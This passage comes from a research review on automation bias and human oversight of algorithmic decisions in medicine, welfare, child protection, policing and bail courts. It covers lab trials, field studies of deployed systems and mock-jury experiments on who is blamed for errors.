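Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases, but helped much less when the models' answers were biased. Step-by-step reasoning did not restore the lost benefit.

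Radiologists in another experiment did benefit from the advice. Some received a single diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no reasoning, some received five ranked possibilities, and others received a detailed chain of reasoning. The researchers did not remove the model's mistakes. HealthManagement's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that the group given the chain of reasoning was the most accurate.

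These results may be compatible. A radiologist can compare each step of an argument with the scan and find the step that fails. An explanation she can't check mainly gives her another reason to agree. The citations in Chanda's study both helped and misled doctors. Doctors adopted correct advice in 77 per cent of cases when they thought a citation supported it and 34 per cent when they did not, but a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer made them more likely to give up a right one.

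Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 American clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85 per cent when they saw the analysis first. The three-point difference could be chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, clinicians who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

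Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so their trial doesn't show whether deciding first helps a doctor reject bad advice, which is the main reason for recommending that order. They did find an unexpected problem with it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI had. The AI's list seems to have been influenced by what the clinician had typed. A designer could avoid this by having the software finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's.

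In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to keep participants from quickly agreeing with a machine's advice by making them wait for it, ask for it or give their own answer first. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. An agency that chooses software based on what staff like would probably reject those designs.

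Withholding some advice can also improve decisions. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) compared constant advice with advice that appeared only when the algorithm was likely to improve on the person's first answer. People responded more strongly to the occasional advice and made more accurate predictions. Those who saw advice every time often failed to notice when it was useful. The method requires software that can predict when its advice will be better than the user's own judgment. The designer also has to decide when advice should appear, which is another decision the user never sees.

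*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warning signals on 72 doctors, who diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and lights from the assessments of three other language models. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). The method leaves much of the checking to other models, so it should work as long as they don't share ChatGPT-5.1's mistakes. A false green light might make doctors even less careful.

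Training and supervision have had more mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events that the machine hadn't flagged. Two-person crews did no better than people working alone, which is discouraging for agencies that require a second person to sign off. The doctors in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of training and were still less accurate when given wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the harm.

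*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, but when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in a simulator, in *Automation Bias*, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, perhaps because they were more careful people to begin with.

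The same pilots often remembered seeing confirming signals that were not there. Similarly, an officer who testifies that he checked a match, or an assessor who says she considered the whole file, may be honest but mistaken.

### What laboratories leave out

Most experiments give people a small number of prepared cases, and a short session can't reproduce the conditions of working through 80 files in a day. The dermatology doctors had 16 questions, and everything they needed was on the page. A caseworker who doubts a score, by contrast, may have to telephone an employer and wait for a payslip while other cases pile up. Time pressure appears to matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, it strengthened the influence of AI advice on pathologists. More experienced pathologists relied on the advice less, which could protect them from its errors or lead them to ignore it when it was right.

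The machines in these studies are also wrong unusually often. Their suggestions were wrong for 30 per cent of the later mammograms in Dratsch's study and for half of the cases in Qazi's. Participants who notice one planted error have good reason to look for more. An official who has seen a month of correct results has much less reason to look, so the experiments may overstate how many of a tool's errors the official would catch. But a tool that is seldom wrong also gives the official fewer chances to be misled.

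How often people see advice may also affect them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more strongly to recommendations as she sees more of them. If real judges behave like this, an experiment that shows scores in half the cases will underestimate how much the scores influence judges in a court that shows them in every case.

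Sanctions are probably the largest omission from these experiments. Participants usually face no penalty for disagreeing with the machine. Ana's caseworker had to write a justification whenever she overrode the system, but not when she agreed with it. naviHealth's staff allegedly risked discipline if patients' stays departed from the program's estimates, and the Australian aged care department planned to raise improper overrides with assessors' employers. Officials can blame the software if they follow a wrong recommendation, but not if they override a correct one.

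Career risk can also lead people to override a machine's advice. A judge who releases a defendant with a low risk score may face public anger if he commits a violent crime, but nobody hears about the low-risk defendant she jailed needlessly, so she has a reason to override low scores but not high ones. Experimenters could imitate this incentive by fining participants for some kinds of mistake, but losing a few dollars is a weak substitute for losing a job. Trials inside working agencies include these pressures. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on one such trial, in which child-protection workers did not mechanically follow an algorithm's predictions.

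## Field studies of officials and clinicians using deployed systems

Field studies follow officials and clinicians at work, under pressures that laboratory experiments leave out. The records seldom show what the correct answer was, so many of these studies report how often staff change the software's result, because that is easiest to count.

### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Staff interviewed each person at a computer and chose from preset answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the software gave each entry between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined the profile. A third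 of the unemployed were placed in profile III, which gave them little access to training or subsidised jobs. They also had no right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

Staff at Polish job centres could change a profile they thought was wrong, but they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Yet in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed, as AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish tool, argues that researchers have concentrated on the limits of human attention and neglected how policy, organisation, profession and technology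 affect whether staff oversee a system.

Spain's police use a program called VioGén when a woman reports a violent partner. An officer asks her set questions, and the software rates her risk of another attack from none to extreme. At the lowest levels officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button. Officers may raise the level by hand. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, says that officers keep the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces that figure to a 2014 study, so the figure may not describe what officers do now.

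In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without protection, and seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The same article credits the system with reducing repeat attacks overall. Her death shows the harm that can follow when police accept a wrong score, but it doesn't show whether officers working without the program would have protected more women. In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system after questions about its effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

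Eticas offered to audit VioGén from the inside, free of charge, but Eticas (2024) says the offer did not lead to an internal audit. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes how Eticas instead examined the system from outside, partly by interviewing survivors. Eighty per cent of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with VioGén. That is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show how often the scores were wrong.

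### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

Critics often cite the Polish and Spanish figures as proof that officials defer to software. They prove less than that. With e, c and f as in the earlier formula for human review (the software's error rate, the share of errors corrected and the share of correct results spoiled), a reviewer of yes-or-no decisions overrides the software at the rate

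e·c + (1 − e)·f

Very different values of e, c and f can give the same override rate. Here are two invented offices that each handle 1,000 cases and override the software in 5 per cent of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Software errors | 50 | 300 |
| Errors that staff correct | 50 | 30 |
| Correct results that staff make wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong results after review | 0 | 290 |

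An inspector who saw only the override rate could not distinguish Office A, where staff review a good tool's decisions perfectly, from Office B, where staff barely improve on those of a bad one.

A low rate of disagreement with the software doesn't prove deference, because an official may have reached the same decision without it. To tell the difference, a researcher has to hide the software's result from the official in some cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this with a bail judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return, and the judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time when it was shown and 69.9 per cent when it was hidden. Showing the recommendation therefore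 reduced disagreements by only about a fifth, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

Nobody seems to have run this test in Poland or Spain. An override count can also miss disagreement that staff express in other ways. A Polish clerk who thought someone deserved a different profile could choose among those 22 answers to try to get that profile, and the computer would record no override. Ana's clerk could have done the same by entering a false payment date. But if most job centres think a tool is useless and staff change only one result in 170, the rules or workload probably prevent at least some justified changes.

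### Child-protection staff in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a program to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20. It also labels the riskiest reports "mandatory", although staff can decline to investigate them if a supervisor agrees.

A technical fault made the program miscalculate some scores, partly by counting past events as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, compares the scores staff saw with recalculated ones. Staff investigated 66 per cent of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. After investigating,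 the county offered services in more than half of the underrated cases and 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that staff had good reason to worry about the underrated ones.

They may not have noticed the fault. They had heard the call, which the program did not use, and they could look up the family's history in the original records, where it was still correct. Australia's aged care assessors also have such information but are not allowed to act on it.

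The Allegheny staff were better at spotting some kinds of error than others. Outside the highest score band, they investigated reports whose scores were too high about as often as correctly scored ones. They had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the program was introduced would do as well.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had simply followed the scores. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) later repeated the analysis with corrected data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

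| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the program | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the program | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Program alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The researchers conclude that staff reduced the program's racial disparity. This is true compared with a policy of following the scores, but the county never adopted that policy. The racial gap in staff decisions was nearly the same as in their earlier decisions, so it may be more accurate to say that staff kept the program from widening it. Whether a smaller gap means more accurate decisions depends on which children were in danger, which is much harder to establish.

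The corrected data reversed the result on accuracy. In the original analysis, the program alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children and staff for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the program and 50.4 per cent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think these data show which is more accurate. The measure was also rather unfair to staff, because it tested them on the outcomes the program was built to predict, such as whether the county later removed a child from home. Staff have to decide whether an investigation would help now, and an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

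### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

The best evidence against human discretion comes from a large city in the eastern United States, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime, and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

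Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether these overrides improved decisions. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 70 of every 100 defendants, they worked out what would have happened had the court released the 70 with the lowest risk scores. Comparing judges only with each other would be misleading, because a judge who jails nearly everyone will have few offences among the people she releases, however poor her judgement.

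Nobody knows how a jailed defendant would have behaved if the judge had released him. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from the behaviour of similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They could make this comparison because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than chance at choosing which cases to override. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, so at least some judges had useful information that it lacked.

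Both groups used the information in the algorithm in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. Weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. After hearing about an unrelated defendant who had committed a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges released fewer people for a while, with no improvement in results. In a survey, they also gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The better judges were no more experienced, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement.

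Judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, which largely rules out other good reasons for detaining or releasing someone. The researchers also got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. Their findings apply less readily to child protection or welfare, where officials are supposed to weigh several aims at once.

Taking discretion away from all the judges would have reduced misconduct on average, but it would also have wasted the skill of the best ones. An agency could in principle give more freedom to officials whose overrides turn out well, but it would need to record every override, follow up the results and have enough cases per official to distinguish skill from luck.

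The risk of blame also affects judges' decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright suggests that judges can deflect blame by pointing to the recommendation if the defendant later commits a crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution did little for public safety.

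### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues also used interim data on 1,891 arrests from the Dane County trial to measure whether the recommendations improved the judge's decisions. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge set cash bail for someone who would have attended court and committed no crime if released without it, or released someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the error rate. The judge also did not choose especially well when to disagree with the formula.

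Following the formula without a judge would have produced more errors, mainly by requiring bail from people who did not need it. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge set it in about a quarter. Most defendants cause no trouble, so a stricter rule will nearly always demand bail from more people who don't need it, even if it ranks their risk well. Angelova and colleagues, whose findings seem to contradict this result, removed the difference in strictness by holding the release rate constant. The Dane County result may therefore reflect where officials set the threshold for bail as much as how well the formula predicts behaviour.

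As Grimon and Mills point out, the trial also covered only one judge, who could have been in the better tenth of judges or the weaker nine-tenths. *Man and machine* concludes from the wider literature that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### A score that helped staff who did not follow it

Grimon and Mills ran a larger trial in a Colorado county, with a tool similar to Allegheny's. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a randomly chosen half of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that estimated how likely the county was to place the child in foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

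Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which the teams had not seen and the software had not used. Children in the group with scores later had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries. They did only slightly better on average, by 0.05 standard deviations, on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, but far fewer of them were among the worst-off 1 per cent.

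The teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the score, and seeing the score did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. But it did change which children they chose. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the teams had the score, compared with 6 per cent when they did not. A researcher who looked only at whether the teams agreed with the software would have concluded that it had no effect.

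The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. When teams had the score, they wrote more about who had custody, the other children in the home and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with the score no longer had to piece together a family's past, so they could pay more attention to the new allegation. The tool's designers had deliberately excluded that allegation from its inputs, so the teams always had important information that the tool lacked. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases.

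The law did not allow a group in which the software decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the software, this rule probably would not have protected children better than the teams using the score did, though the difference was too small to be sure. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families.

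The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The improvement in the harm index was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the fall in injuries was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Hospital visits are an indirect measure of maltreatment, and the number of children who went into foster care did not detectably change. The trial also cannot show whether one tired caseworker with a queue of files would benefit as much as a team of five that had to agree unanimously.

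### Breast screening in Sweden

Software can also help by determining how much human attention each case gets. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided which women to call back.

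The new arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. Radiologists using it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard arrangement, while false alarms rose from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent. A low score could have led a single radiologist to miss cancers that a second would have caught. To check for this, researchers counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. The final results, published in January 2026, were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, so fewer readings did not lead to more missed cancers.

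This outcome is much better than laboratory studies of automation bias would suggest, probably because the experimenters planted far more errors than good screening software makes. MASAI tested the arrangement as a whole, so it doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the software or were misled by it. Some of the additional cancers detected might never have caused harm. The result supports this division of labour in a programme with experienced radiologists, but it would be risky to assume it would work as well in a hospital that bought the software to hire fewer of them.

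### Whether doctors lose skill

A doctor can correct software only while she can still do the task herself. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had started using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They wanted to know what happened when doctors who had got used to the software worked without it.

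Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the clinics introduced the software with 648 from the three months after, all done without its help. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and concentrated less without it.

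A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The clinics carried out far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, so doctors may have been more rushed. Patients were not randomly assigned to examinations with or without the software, so those who went without it may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before it arrived. Unless the software made doctors worse while they were using it, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

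The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients. The study is a reasonable warning, but weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose. A stronger study would introduce the software in randomly chosen clinics and regularly test how doctors in every clinic perform without it. If the effect is real, reviewers would gradually lose effective authority even though their legal powers and the software stayed the same.

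### Software that chooses whose case to examine

In all these studies, somebody looked at every case, but when software selects the cases, staff see only the ones it picks. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department says a member of staff will always decide the outcome. It also says Universal Credit reviews have already prevented £1.7 billion in incorrect payments, so it has good reason to choose claims well.

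The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error, so about 79 of every 100 people who have to produce documents and answer questions had been receiving the right amount. A good model could reduce that burden by finding the same errors with fewer reviews. To check that it does, the department would also have to review a random sample of claims, because staff who see only the claims the model selects won't learn about the errors it misses.

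The research group also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. Careful reviewers can't correct this. Suppose there are 1,000 disabled claimants and 1,000 others, and a model puts 80 disabled claimants and 20 others in its highest risk band, and 320 and 380 in the next. With staff for 800 reviews, the department examines 40 per cent of each group. With staff for only 100, it examines 8 per cent of disabled claimants and 2 per cent of the others, using the same model. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) prove more generally that when an agency allocates scarce services such as housing by working down a ranked list, the ratio between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink.

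DWP keeps some of the model's criteria confidential so that fraudsters can't get around them. This is sensible, but it means claimants can't dispute why they were reviewed, though they can dispute the result.

The harm a mistake does depends heavily on whether the agency keeps paying people while it checks. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, used travel records to look for parents who had left the country but still received child benefit. It hoped to save £350 million over five years. It stopped the payments first and then asked parents to show that they still lived in Britain. This affected 23,794 parents, according to figures from The Guardian reported by Polish Express, a Polish-language news site. HMRC had wrongly stopped the payments of 17,048 of them, or 72 per cent. Just over 1,100 were not entitled to the money, and more than 5,500 cases were unresolved.

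People who had emigrated may have been less likely to reply, so the unresolved cases probably include many correct suspensions. But even if all the unresolved cases were correct, more than seven in ten suspensions were mistakes. One parent had never boarded her flight because her child had a seizure at check-in. Another had gone abroad to collect her husband's remains, and the records did not show her return.

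HMRC was relying on a list of departures that was missing some return journeys. In a pilot, it had checked parents' tax and employment records, which could show that a parent was still being paid by a British employer and so had probably not emigrated. It dropped this check from the full scheme and restored it after the mistakes became public.

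## Surveys, interviews and mock juries on who is blamed

A parent who lost child benefit because of HMRC's incomplete travel records could blame the computer, the official who answers the telephone, or the department that dropped the employment check. Theories of responsibility differ on which she will blame. If people treat software as an agent in its own right, as Nissenbaum feared, the humans involved may escape blame. If Elish is right about moral crumple zones, the nearest person takes the blame. People may also blame the institution that chose the software. Researchers have tested these predictions by giving people invented cases and varying who or what made the mistake.

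### Radiologists before a mock jury

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two lawsuits against a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case he had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

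In the brain-bleed case, 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleeding that the radiologist missed, compared with 56.3 per cent when the story did not mention AI. When the AI had missed the bleeding too, 50.0 per cent sided with the patient, but the difference from the story without AI could be due to chance. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the chest case, with 78.7 per cent siding with the patient if the AI had found the cancer and 64 or 65 per cent if the AI had missed it or the radiologist had not used AI.

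Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic". The jurors may also have had a better reason, since missing a bleed seems more careless when a program has already shown the radiologist where it is.

Some participants were told what share of the scans that the AI called clear were abnormal. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, this information cut support for the patient from 50.0 to 34.0 per cent. The doctor in this version had agreed with the AI, so the result doesn't seem to fit Bernstein's explanation that error rates remind people that AI is fallible and so make them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it. Participants may have thought that a bleed missed by a usually reliable program must have been hard to see.

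In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When he had read the scan once, with the AI's result already in front of him, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient. When he had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9 per cent did, even though he had missed the bleed twice. Jurors were presumably more lenient in that case because he had formed his own opinion.

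Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that reading scans twice takes longer but should reduce liability. The benefit to patients is less clear, because in the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis were no more accurate than those who saw it first. A hospital might therefore gain mainly legal protection from the extra time.

### Doctors who accept or reject a machine's advice

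Bernstein's study was about radiologists who had missed something, but in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied a doctor's choice of treatment. They recruited a representative sample of American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356 who passed comprehension checks. Each read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

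Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, while in America lay jurors choose between the two sides' experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
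|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 sample, participants rated the doctor 1.22 points more favorably when she followed the AI's advice, whichever dose she gave, and 0.68 points more favorably when she gave the standard dose, whatever the AI had advised. They judged the doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice less harshly than the one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. Legal scholars had expected a doctor to run the greater risk by following unusual advice.

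By 2023 the AI's agreement raised American participants' ratings by only 0.42 points, and the difference between those two doctors was no longer statistically significant. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept advice would grow as AI became more common. It seems to have shrunk, though the two samples came from different recruitment companies and may not be strictly comparable. The German physicians were the most lenient group, and they rated the doctor who followed unusual advice as highly as the one who followed standard advice, so a court-appointed expert may be no more hostile to AI than a jury.

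Nearly all these averages are above the midpoint of the scale. Most participants apparently thought a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, even though it harmed the patient.

### The bind for a doctor who disagrees

The chemotherapy experiments had no version without AI, so they can't show whether the doctor gained by agreeing with it or lost by disagreeing. Bernstein's experiment had one, and nearly all of the effect there was a penalty for disagreeing.

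Suppose a program flags bleeding on ten scans and a radiologist thinks all ten flags are false alarms. She is right about nine. If she overrides them all, one patient has a missed bleed, and the hospital's records may show that the program flagged it. If she accepts them all, nine patients get unnecessary tests or go without a drug they needed, but they may never learn that she doubted the flags. Overriding is better for most patients, but worse for her if the patient with the missed bleed sues. Which policy is better overall depends on how serious a missed bleed is, but her legal risk gives her an additional reason to accept flags, separate from the patients' interests.

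Doctors also worry about being blamed for agreeing too readily with AI. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians, all of whom feared that doctors would rely on AI without thinking and that this could amount to negligence. One said of prescribing that "it's still 100% on me". Another worried that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected a recommendation could affect their liability. A hospital that keeps no such record may protect its doctors, but it can't study whose overrides help patients in the way that Angelova and colleagues studied judges' overrides.

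Fear of liability may fade with use. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluated a program that prioritised chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Before the program was introduced, radiologists named liability as their main ethical and legal concern. Once they were using it, they soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they knew the patient's history and the program analysed only the X-ray. Their confidence doesn't show how a court would treat a mistaken override.

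Surveys suggest that clinicians don't agree on who ought to be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites an older European Society of Radiology survey in which 41 per cent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcomes, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

### Judges, agencies and suppliers

Albright suggested that bail judges use recommendations as an excuse if a defendant reoffends. Three American samples in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* suggest that the public would not accept this excuse. Participants read about a judge who, either alone or with advice, decided to give probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In the first two samples, people blamed the judge slightly more when he had followed an algorithm than when he had decided alone,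 by about 9 per cent of the scale. Rejecting its advice raised blame by about 6 per cent. In the third sample, neither difference was statistically significant.

Participants also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect as advice from software. Some participants seem to have thought that a judge who followed an algorithm had failed to use his own judgement. Judges who believe that the public will excuse them for following a recommendation may still do so to protect themselves, even if that belief is wrong.

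In the largest of these experiments, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025), 2,483 people in the Netherlands held a public body just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person. But they held it more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside supplier had. An agency can therefore reduce its blame by buying software, although it chose the supplier and still makes the decisions. This is close to Nissenbaum's worry about many hands.

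*The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) reports the opposite result from a survey of 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed the authorities less for administrative errors if AI had made or assisted the decision. The results may differ because the countries do, but the Dutch experiment was also about discrimination, which people may find harder to excuse than an ordinary mistake. The Dutch public had also just seen several years of news about the childcare benefits scandal. I would not assume that either result holds in a third country.

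*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey by the research organisation RAND in which Americans judged algorithms more harshly than people for identical decisions about employment and unemployment. Respondents considered the algorithms less fair, less accurate and less transparent, though not consistently more biased. They were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action over an algorithm's decision. However, stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour. Few American patients appealed refusals of nursing-facility care, although an appeal is much easier than a lawsuit.

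A software error can also damage trust in unrelated programs. In 13 studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that people generalised a government algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalised an official's failure to other officials. They called this algorithmic transference. Agencies therefore have some shared interest in preventing each other's failures, but the effect may also unfairly reduce trust in a simple, accurate program that has little in common with the one that failed.

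### Blame that the machine cannot bear

Jurors may think an AI is at fault, but they can't order it to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who gets the blame instead. They presented 199 American participants with accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Thirty-six per cent gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

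Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user rather than the company. Nguyen and colleagues found this shift in 27 to 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it. That range is too wide to show how common the shift is, but even a small shift can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose a juror moves 5 percentage points of fault from the AI to a victim who lost US$100,000. The victim loses US$5,000 in compensation under a rule that reduces it in proportion to fault, and all of it under contributory negligence, an American doctrine that bars anyone even partly at fault from recovering.

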